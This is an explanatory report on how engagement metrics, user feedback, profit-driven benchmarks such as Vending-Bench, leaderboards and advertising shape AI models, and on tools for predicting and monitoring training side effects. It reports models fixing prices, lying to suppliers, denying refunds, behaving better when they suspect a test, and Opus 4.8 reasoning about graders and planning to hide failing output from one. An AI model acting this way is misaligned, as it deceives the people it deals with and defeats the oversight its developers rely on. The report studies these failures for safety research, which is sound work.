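The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because the researchers had found that people often read neutral replies as approval. The disapproving chatbot in the live chats had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may well prefer praise to condemnation but like a balanced answer more than either. It is also unclear how far the approving chatbot misled anyone in the live chats, since nobody had established who was at fault in the conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

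Each participant talked to only one chatbot and reported only an intention to return. The reports about HH, by contrast, concern people who actually came back more often. But HH differed from other versions in several ways, so flattery may not have been why they did.

### Time spent and return visits

Some companies openly optimise for engagement. Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal for these chatbots as increasing the breadth and depth of user engagement. Trained annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and Meta trained reward models on the rankings, then ran a seven-day A/B test on each new version. Seven of the eight versions released between July 2024 and April 2025 improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

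Users' own clicks were used less, because they remained too noisy even after heavy filtering. Nie and colleagues tried predicting several kinds of reaction and kept two, a thumbs-up and a further message within ten minutes. They used these predictions only to help choose fine-tuning examples. Besides engagement, the later models improved at following their characters' instructions, from 59.2% of the time to 84.8%. The team assessed its models on engagement, safety and how well they stayed in character, none of which measures whether people were better off for having talked to them.

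OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that people find ChatGPT useful. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for its product team. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company-wide goal like that affects which versions look like successes, though it doesn't show that anyone used the figure to train a model.

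Time spent is a poor measure of usefulness for most tasks. A model that fixes a spreadsheet formula in one message takes less of the user's time than one that needs ten. Return visits are a better measure, since people tend to give up on tools that don't work, but people may also come back for company or praise.

OpenAI and MIT studied 981 ChatGPT users for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made some of them lonelier, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, a developer that treats heavy use as success will count many of the people doing worst as successes.

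### The case for listening to users

Han and colleagues argue that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers, so their choices may not match what everyday users want. A user who asks how to cook or repair something knows whether the answer worked, while a rater can usually judge only whether it sounds right. Users also ask about things that no test designer thought of. OpenAI finds thumbs-down clicks useful because they usually mean that something went wrong.

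User feedback also exposed the GPT-4o problem, which the A/B test had missed. Users complained loudly as soon as the update reached everyone, and OpenAI acted within days. Part of the reason may be that users can explain what is wrong in a written complaint, but not by withholding a thumbs-up.

It is also unclear who should decide what is good for people. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, the model's fans protested, partly because they found the newer model cold. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day. Many of them presumably knew about its reputation and wanted it anyway. Their loyalty is a reason to offer a warm personality, but it doesn't show that the model gave them good advice. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT,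 and three of those people died. These cases can't show how common such harm is or how often the chatbot caused it.

The argument for user feedback seems strongest when it is used to find faults or when people can check the answer themselves. It is weakest when feedback is used as a reward for personal advice, because users may not discover for months, if ever, that the advice was bad.

### Measuring benefit separately from approval

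To tell whether users benefit from a model's responses or only approve of them, a developer needs a second measure that flattery or a hidden mistake would not improve. The right second measure depends on the original metric.

| Metric | How it can rise without helping the user | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The user can't see the mistake | Compare the answer with the facts, such as whether the booking exists |
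| Heart reactions | The answer is warm but empty | Have people who are not the user rate its usefulness |
| Length of conversation | The model takes ten messages to do the work of one | Record whether the user finished the task, and how soon |
| Return visits | The user comes back for praise | Ask weeks later what happened after the advice |

Developers could test a model for sycophancy before release using the Reddit posts from Cheng and colleagues' study. A model that tells most of those posters they did nothing wrong is probably too agreeable. Developers could also describe one dispute to the model twice, each time as a different party to it. If it tells both parties that they are entirely in the right, its answer depends on who is describing the dispute rather than on the facts.

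Averages can hide harm to a small group, so A/B results also need to be broken down by type of user and conversation. Suppose a new version encourages the worst ideas of 2% of users, and their thumbs-up rate rises by 30 percentage points while everyone else's stays the same. The overall rate rises by 0.6 points, which looks like a modest improvement.

A longer A/B test could follow some users for months and ask about their sleep, friendships and work as well as their opinion of the chatbot. Assigning versions at random would keep lonely people's choice to use the chatbot more from skewing the comparison. But OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o every few months, so a version might be replaced before its test finished.

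Developers can also limit how much user approval adds to a model's reward. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer already scores highly for helpfulness, so that a cheerful goodbye can't make up for an unhelpful reply. They did not test this, and it would depend on the helpfulness score being harder to game than user approval.

Even a well-timed follow-up can mislead if it asks for an opinion. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise to a friend, they may still think the advice was excellent a month later. Asking whether the two are speaking again would be more informative.

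## Training and selecting models for profit, sales and leaderboard scores

Developers can train a model to do well in business, or choose the version that earns the most or ranks highest on a leaderboard. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with adversarial agents, such as a supplier that tries to cheat. It then found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left the training out of the next model, Opus 4.8.

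Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the new model no longer misbehaved in a simulated business as Opus 4.7 had. But it also made less money, because it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model ethical.

### Vending-Bench 2

The simulated business was Vending-Bench 2, a test from the company Andon Labs. A model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds wholesalers, orders stock by email, fills the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after a deal, honest ones can go out of business, and customers write to demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

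Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores a model on its final bank balance and tells it in the system prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". A lie therefore lowers the score only if it loses business. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other, but each is scored separately. Rivals can agree to keep prices high, which would be illegal price-fixing in a real market.

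Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. The best model so far, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515. Models therefore still have plenty of honest ways to earn more.

### Six Claude models

Andon Labs has published results for a series of Claude models:

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Price cartels, lies to suppliers and about refunds |
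| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Much the same as Opus 4.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | Below the top ten | Price-fixing, but less often |
| Fable 5 | Below the top ten | Price-fixing and a false quote to a supplier |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Cartels in all six arena games |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | No collusion, but lies to suppliers and refused refunds |

The tenth-place score on the leaderboard was $7,343. The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is much smaller than their margins of error, $2,094 and $1,181.

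Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run paid over $9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, and after one agreement it raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When it turned down a dishonest plan, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had more often given ethical reasons.

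Fable 5 came out less than two weeks later and behaved worse. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. That difference is suggestive but not conclusive, because a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude.

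Opus 5 went further. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented rival bids and broke 11 truces with competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two. Over six arena games, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. If the two models received similar complaints, Opus 5 saved only about $108 a game by ignoring them.

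Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part, but it kept lying to suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 5.5 telling a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than Opus 5.5 had really paid. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price.

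That exchange suggests how training a model to run a business could teach it to be dishonest. If a developer used the final balance as the reward, the lie would raise it by saving 35 cents on every can, and training would make similar lies more likely. Honest haggling might get the same discount, but it would earn the same reward as lying. Anthropic has not said what reward it used for Opus 4.7, so this may not be what happened.

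A high balance doesn't require lying either. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and, according to Andon Labs, never lied. Fable 5 misbehaved and earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. A developer who chose between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 by balance alone would pick the one that joined cartels, but a developer who chose among all the models that way would pick GPT-6 Astra.

Some GPT models also acted dishonestly. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for. In an earlier arena game, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to agree to a minimum drink price of $2.15 and then charged $2.14. Сизов (2026) adds in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian news report, that Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight.

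### Whether the training caused the conduct

The table is weaker evidence than an experiment in which Anthropic added business training, then removed it, and saw the dishonesty appear and then disappear.

A model told that only its balance counts may treat lying as part of the task, like bluffing in poker. If so, the lying comes from the prompt, and adding a sentence that forbids false claims might stop it. But the prompt can't explain why models given the same aim behaved so differently. Some of that difference must come from how developers trained them, though not necessarily from training on business tasks.

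Models also often work out that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that cheats simulated customers might treat real ones fairly. However, in one run Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered proposing a price-fixing pact.

A model can also behave better when its prompt mentions a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by mentioning that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The post describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment,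 but it suggests that a model's honesty in a simulation may depend on the purpose it infers for the simulation.

Andon Labs has since started a test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents invent businesses and compete for profit. One of the businesses, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. Because the customers are real, the agents have one less excuse for cheating, although they may still believe someone is testing them.

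The link to training relies on Anthropic's own explanation. The company can see its training runs and says it investigates how different training environments affect alignment, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But in its short account of the business training, Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks or report how much dishonesty they added. Opus 4.6 and another Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, misbehaved in similar ways, but Anthropic mentions the training only in connection with Opus 4.7. It is also unclear whether Anthropic used some form of business training again for Fable 5 or Opus 5.

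The fall in Opus 4.8's earnings has other possible causes. When Andon Labs reran the test with reasoning effort set to "High" instead of "Max", the model did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At "Max" it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so it had to compress its record of earlier events more often and may have forgotten more. It also did poorly on Blueprint-Bench 2, which Andon Labs lists under robotics, and a lack of business training seems unlikely to explain that result.

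A direct test would train two copies of the same checkpoint identically, except that only one would get the business tasks. Both would then run the same business under several prompts, including one with an instruction to deal honestly. If the copy trained on business tasks lied more under every prompt, that would be strong evidence that the training increased lying.

Opus 5 looks very different in Anthropic's general safety tests. The model's *System Card* (2026) calls it the company's most aligned to date on an automated audit, in which other models put it through many simulated situations. Both findings can be right, since few conversations resemble a year of competing for money. The card's capability results also omit Vending-Bench, which Anthropic had included for Opus 4.8. A company planning to use a model for purchasing or pricing should therefore test it on those jobs.

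### Training models to win customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) provide the before-and-after comparison that is missing for Opus 4.7, although with much smaller models. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

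The model wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom commented on the two versions and chose one. In the simpler method, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. The second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The researchers did not reward deception, and they prompted the models to stay truthful.

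GPT-4o then checked the messages against the source texts. These are the results for text feedback:

| Job and model | Wins against the untrained model | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
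| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of. After training with text feedback, it wrote that the case was silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in social media posts.

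The figures in the abstract make the effect sound larger than it was. They pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% sales gain had a 5.7% rise in deception. The 14.0% is also a relative increase from a low starting rate. If the model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, about three more pitches were misleading. The increase for Qwen's social media posts was much larger, from about 17 posts in 1,000 to 48.

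The idea that a model gains sales by giving up honesty fits some of these results better than others. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but barely won more customers, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and less misleading. This suggests that the simulated readers did not always reward falsehood, and that some of the errors may have been a side effect of fine-tuning. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would help to separate the effect of the readers' preferences from that of fine-tuning itself, but the main comparisons don't include one.

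El and Zou checked one result by showing people pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. People chose the trained version's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the simulated figure. This is good evidence that the simulated customers predicted what real ones would choose. The test didn't measure whether people would have chosen the same descriptions if they had known which claims were false.

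These experiments are better evidence than Vending-Bench that training for a commercial result can change a model's honesty, because the trained and untrained models did the same jobs. They don't measure how large the effect would be in a frontier model with far more safety training.

### Leaderboards as commercial targets

A high place on a public leaderboard brings publicity and customers, so developers have a reason to train for it. The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, where visitors vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models.

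In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, which put it in second place. Meta had earned this rating with an experimental version optimised for conversation, not the version people could download. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

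Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. Developers could choose which result to make public. Publishing only the best result is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, and it raises the published rating even if every version is equally good. If random variation in the votes gave each rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating among 27 identical models would be about 20 points too high on average.

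Private testing also gives a developer prompts and votes to learn from. Singh and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on arena data more than doubled its win rate on a related test built from arena prompts. Some of that gain could reflect a better understanding of what people ask, but the gain may not carry over to other tasks. LMArena disputed parts of the paper and argued that testing before release helps developers find the version people prefer. Several of the researchers behind the paper worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the same leaderboard.

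Stricter rules can stop a company from advertising one model and releasing another, but not from training for whatever the leaderboard rewards. Models may also now learn about a test without anyone intending it. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from a paper about it, including that each product had its own price sensitivity. This did not help the model, which treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps, placed orders too small for wholesale discounts, and finished 12th.

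### Advertising in assistants

Advertising gives a developer a direct financial interest in what an assistant recommends. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US in February 2026. It said the ads would be labeled and separate from ChatGPT's answers, and would not influence those answers. Anthropic said the same month that Claude would remain ad-free.

Keeping advertisements out of the answers rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, in which a company tells the model to favour a sponsor. That would be an instruction, like the one in Vending-Bench to maximise the balance, so a developer could remove it by editing the system prompt. The model's recommendations should then change at once.

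A preference learned in training would be harder to remove. If ad clicks or purchases became part of the reward, the model might learn to steer conversations towards things people can buy, and keep doing so even when the prompt mentions no sponsor. Releasing whichever version brings in more advertising revenue in an A/B test could have a similar but weaker effect. That version may earn more because it is more useful, or because it more often turns a question about poor sleep into a discussion of mattresses, even though no advertiser has paid for any particular answer.

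Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking for the same recommendation with no sponsor named, with the sponsor named, and with a competitor named as sponsor. If the recommendation changes to match the named sponsor, the model is responding to the prompt. If the model favours the same brand every time, the preference comes from training, but it could be an honest judgement of quality or a habit learned from pretraining text. Comparing checkpoints from before and after the commercial training would show whether that training created the preference.

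## Predicting and monitoring what a training run will teach

According to Ye and colleagues, the dishonesty that business training caused in Claude Opus 4.7 was discovered only after Anthropic had released the model. Developers would rather know about a side effect before paying for the training run, or at least before it finishes. Before training, they can examine the data and the starting model. During training, they can also examine checkpoints, rewards and transcripts of the model's attempts at each task.

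### Predicting side effects by reading the data

Ye and colleagues built 6,575 datasets with known effects to test how well people and language models can foresee side effects. Most contain 150 prompts and responses. Each dataset makes a model trained on it more likely to show one of eight behaviours: recommending self-harm, encouraging drink-driving, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting like someone from the past, losing its composure under criticism, pushing academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity.

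They had three criteria for a good dataset:

- **Elicitation:** After fine-tuning on the dataset, a model shows the behaviour more than it did before. A language model scores its answers to 75–96 test prompts, and the average has to exceed the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the original model.
- **Naturalness:** The dataset looks like ordinary post-training data. A language model compares datasets two at a time, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns its choices into ratings.
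- **Surprisingness:** Someone reading the dataset would not expect the effect. Language models acting as auditors read it and guess what it will do, and the dataset scores higher the more often they are wrong.

These criteria conflict. For example, adding examples of a distressed assistant would make a model more distressed, but any reader could see why. Ye and colleagues required only that entries meet the elicitation criterion and published scores for the other two, so the collection ranges from easy to hard.

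The search had two stages. In the first, four methods produced candidate datasets, with a fairly cheap open model, Gemma 4 31B, as the judge. One method, data evolution, starts with 200 short descriptions of possible datasets. A language model writes three datasets from each description, and the researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each dataset. They keep the best descriptions, replace the rest with slightly edited copies of good ones, and repeat the cycle for 40 generations. Across the eight behaviours, this took about 190,000 fine-tuning runs.

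A search this long can find datasets that the judge scores highly even though they are not natural or surprising, the same over-optimisation problem that affects reward models. So in the second stage, stronger models that were not used in the search scored the candidates again. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still had the intended effect. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

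Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of the datasets by choosing from the eight behaviours. They excluded four people who missed an obvious effect in a check question. In 63% of trials, the other 21 named a behaviour that the dataset causes, compared with 50% for random guessing. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86%.

Random guessing does so well because most of the datasets cause more than one behaviour, and the researchers counted any of them as correct. They noticed the extra behaviours only after the study. Under the original scoring, which accepted only the behaviour the dataset was built to cause, random guessing scored 12.5%, people scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%.

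The 57% seems the better measure of the model's skill. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the target behaviour, it usually answered that the dataset would cause resistance to shutdown, which was true of 67% of the 64 datasets. Anyone who gave that answer every time would have outscored the human experts. The experts were also at a disadvantage because they spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and in most trials looked at only the first ten examples.

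Most of the effects don't depend on the small model used in the search. When the researchers fine-tuned five other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, 72% of the datasets had the effect on all five. For datasets that all three multiple-choice auditors had got wrong, the figure was 53%, so some of the most surprising effects may be specific to one model. Some datasets also didn't produce their effect again when the researchers repeated the training. Each dataset had only 150 synthetic examples, while a commercial mix has hundreds of thousands, and the surrounding data could dilute a side effect or, as with the bird names, strengthen it.

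### Predicting what preference data will amplify

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining the insides of models, predict what a model will learn from a dataset using the starting model's own activations, whereas a person or another language model reading the dataset has to guess. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account, and Goodfire's post *Predictive Data Debugging* describes the same experiments for a wider audience, so the post is not independent confirmation of the paper. Goodfire is also building the method into a commercial product.

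The method works on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as refusal or bold text. The main version has five steps:

1. Run every pair through the starting model and record which features are active in each answer.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, so that each group stands for a broader concept.
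3. Group the pairs by topic, using the features active in either answer. This step ignores which answer the raters chose, because the groups would otherwise already contain the result.
4. For each pair and concept, calculate $u$, the share of the concept's features active only in the chosen answer minus the share active only in the rejected one.
5. Compare the average $u$ for a topic with the average for all other pairs, and keep differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

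The final comparison is

$$\Delta = \bar{u}_{\text{topic}} - \bar{u}_{\text{other pairs}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the concept of refusal has ten features. In one pair about weapons, four of them are active only in the rejected answer and none are active only in the chosen one, so $u$ is −0.4. If $u$ averages −0.30 over pairs about weapons and −0.05 over all other pairs, then $\Delta$ is −0.25. This suggests that training on the data will make the model less likely to refuse requests about weapons.

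Bhalla and colleagues tested such predictions on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used for the Olmo models. They trained a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on it with direct preference optimisation and had the model answer Dolci prompts before and after this training. For each group of features, they compared the change predicted from the data with the change observed in the answers. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation between groups (reported R² of 0.9).

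Goodfire presents this figure as evidence that it can predict which behaviours training will amplify or suppress, but that claim is broader than the figure supports. The R² concerns the activity of feature groups across the whole dataset, in one model, on the kinds of prompt it had trained on. It doesn't mean that a developer could foresee nine out of ten changes that users would notice. When Bhalla and colleagues predicted changes for individual kinds of prompt, R² fell to 0.58. They think this is because many of those kinds each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs. Goodfire also begins its post by promising to predict the effects of reinforcement learning, although the experiments used direct preference optimisation.

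The specific problems that the method uncovered are more persuasive than the R²:

- Some chosen answers complied with harmful requests presented as fiction. After training on the preference data, models of several sizes complied with harmful requests more often.
- The model gave many more links when users asked about sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented.
- General tests of sycophancy barely changed, but the model began to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics.
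- One group of pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish. The rejected answers were polite refusals.

A developer would probably test for harmful compliance anyway. Standard sycophancy tests would have missed the physics problem, and developers would be very unlikely to write a test for the fish.

Finding a problem in advance doesn't guarantee a fix. Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a score for the unwanted concept from the reward, which restored refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the gain in general ability. But of four narrower behaviours they tried to reduce, including the physics sycophancy, only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount. Filtering out fan-fiction pairs did not stop the model from learning to write questionable fan fiction. A variant of the method found a much larger group of similar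 examples in the data for the earlier fine-tuning stage. Developers therefore need to check the data for every stage, since preference training can amplify something the model learned earlier.

The researchers also planted a problem by rewriting answers to 5% of the prompts to mention goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of standard test questions. Several interventions during training greatly reduced this. However, the researchers built their goblin detector from separate examples of text about goblins, so the experiment is better evidence that they can suppress a known problem than that they can discover an unknown one. Testing the method on Ye and colleagues' datasets would show whether it works better than asking a frontier model.

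### Working out the reward from checkpoints

During training, a developer can watch how the model's answers change. Obj-Disco, which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses those changes to describe the reward in plain language. They designed it for completed runs, but a developer could also apply it to checkpoints from an unfinished run.

The method assumes that a complicated reward $r$ is roughly a combination of a few simple objectives. In its linear form,

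$$r(x,y) \approx \hat{r}(x,y) = w_1 o_1(x,y) + w_2 o_2(x,y) + \dots + w_k o_k(x,y)$$

where $o_j$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well answer $y$ meets objective $j$, and $w_j$ is that objective's weight. The user decides how many objectives, $k$, to look for. Obj-Disco then builds the list one objective at a time:

1. It takes a sample of prompts, with answers from every checkpoint and the reward each answer earned, and selects the prompts on which the current list predicts the reward worst.
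2. A language model reads the answers to those prompts in order of checkpoint and describes the main trend. It also sees the objectives already on the list, so that it looks for something new.
3. Another language model scores answers on each proposed objective. The program picks the proposal that most reduces the prediction error.
4. Several language models score answers using only the objective's description. If their scores differ too much from the original ones, the description is too vague and the program drops the objective.
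5. The program also checks that the average score follows a predictable trend across checkpoints, such as a steady rise or a rise that levels off. If it does, the objective joins the list.

The prediction error in the third step is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\left[\left(r(x,y)-\hat{r}(x,y)\right)^2\right]}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model at checkpoint $t$ and $T$ is the number of checkpoints. Squaring the differences makes the program concentrate on answers whose reward the list gets badly wrong.

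Chen and colleagues applied this to a model they trained for helpfulness with an open reward model. In one run, the weights were 0.35 for clearer and more specific practical advice, 0.27 for longer answers, and 0.08 for more permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts. Raising an answer's length score from 0.2 to 0.7 adds 0.135 to its predicted reward, while the same rise in permissiveness adds 0.04. Training therefore pushed mainly towards detail and length, and slightly towards permissiveness, which the reward model's developers presumably did not intend.

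The headline figure of more than 90% comes from training a second model on the discovered list instead of the real reward. Chen and colleagues then calculate

$$\text{Model-Fit} = \frac{\text{real reward earned by the model trained on the list}}{\text{real reward earned by the model trained on the real reward}}$$

Obj-Disco's lists of objectives reproduced more than 90% of the reward in every setting tested. This score doesn't measure how many of the objectives a list includes, so a list could omit one with a small weight, such as permissiveness, and still score above 90%, even if that objective is the one a safety team most needs to know about.

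In 58.8% of 34 runs on the helpfulness example, Obj-Disco found an objective that a language model judged to be misaligned. Using a list of 15 objectives written in advance found one in 44.1% of runs, and asking a language model for objectives in one go never did. A developer who ran Obj-Disco once would therefore miss the problem about 41% of the time. Running it three times would cut that to about 7%.

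Intermediate checkpoints seem to help Obj-Disco. It found critical misaligned behaviour in three of four runs when it had the whole series of checkpoints, but in only one of four when it had just the first and last. Four runs are too few to estimate the benefit reliably. People also found the results hard to use. When shown sample answers that Obj-Disco had selected to illustrate an objective, they identified the right objective from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

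Obj-Disco needs the checkpoints and a reward score for every answer it examines. Companies rarely share either for commercial models, so in practice only a model's developer can run Obj-Disco on it.

### Reviewing training transcripts for Opus 4.8

Transcripts can show how a model is earning its reward, which a description of the reward doesn't show. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of its reinforcement learning. Tools built on Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers read summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

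In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model tried to work out what would please a grader, even where that conflicted with the purpose of the task. That is at least a few hundred cases in a sample of that size. Sometimes the model decided what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, and sometimes it gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

Some of this happened in tasks that did not mention grading. For example, an early version of the model had to add a promotional post to a business's scheduling tool. It began reasoning about what "the grader" would check, and listed the discount code, the web address and the absence of hashtags.

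Anthropic called this speculation the most concerning trend in the model's training because it suggests that Opus 4.8 may prioritize appearing to succeed over actually succeeding. It also reported that the final model showed no clear instances of similar open reasoning and made fewer misleading claims about its work than earlier models did.

A model can also take a grader into account without writing anything about it. Anthropic looked for this with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's activations into short descriptions. The company sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each, and used a Claude-based classifier to check whether any description concerned a grader. About 5% of episodes showed signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. Another classifier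 labelled 0.5% of all episodes "exploitative", meaning that the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader.

These figures don't show that unspoken speculation is 50 times as common as written speculation. The 0.1% covers only reasoning that departed from the purpose of the task, while the 5% covers any unspoken awareness of a grader, much of which could be harmless. The 0.5% is more comparable to the 0.1%, but it includes episodes where the prompt mentioned grading. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates. It thinks the 5% could be too low, since 50 tokens are a small part of most episodes, and warns that the average over training may not apply to the released model. The result is still a good reason not to rely on written reasoning alone.

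Anthropic's most reassuring conclusion, that the speculation did not lead to more bad behaviour, is not fully supported. The company had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review a draft of the alignment assessment, and the review included the criticism that "no evaluation specifically tests for training-gaming". Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements. Good results on general tests can't rule out training-gaming, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects grading would also do well on them.

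Opus 4.8 openly tried to game a grader at least once outside training. During internal use, the grader, a language model, checked the last 400 kilobytes of Opus 4.8's transcript for failing tests and told it to keep working. Opus 4.8 decided the grader was wrong. It planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the part the grader checked. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare.

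Anthropic also monitored features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception and reward hacking, and reviewed transcripts in which one of these features was unusually active. It sometimes corrected training problems it found this way, but never used the features directly as a training signal, which could have taught the model to evade the monitoring.

### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need the fewest resources and can be done in time to cancel the run. A trial run on a smaller model is worth including, since 82% of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found using a 1.7-billion-parameter model had the same effect on a 14-billion-parameter one. None of these checks replaces testing the finished model.

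| When | Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Ask frontier models to list likely side effects | The data | Effects with no visible link to the examples. With four guesses per dataset, Claude Opus 4.8 named nothing close to the target behaviour for 19% of the collection |
| Before training | Compare features in chosen and rejected answers | Preference pairs, the starting model's activations and a sparse autoencoder | Behaviour limited to rare kinds of prompt |
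| Before training | Fine-tune a small model and test it | Some computing and a wide range of test prompts | Behaviours nobody thought to test, and effects that appear only in the larger model or the full mix |
| Throughout training | Review a sample of transcripts | The model's written reasoning, a language model to summarise it and people to read the worst cases | Anything the model does not write down |
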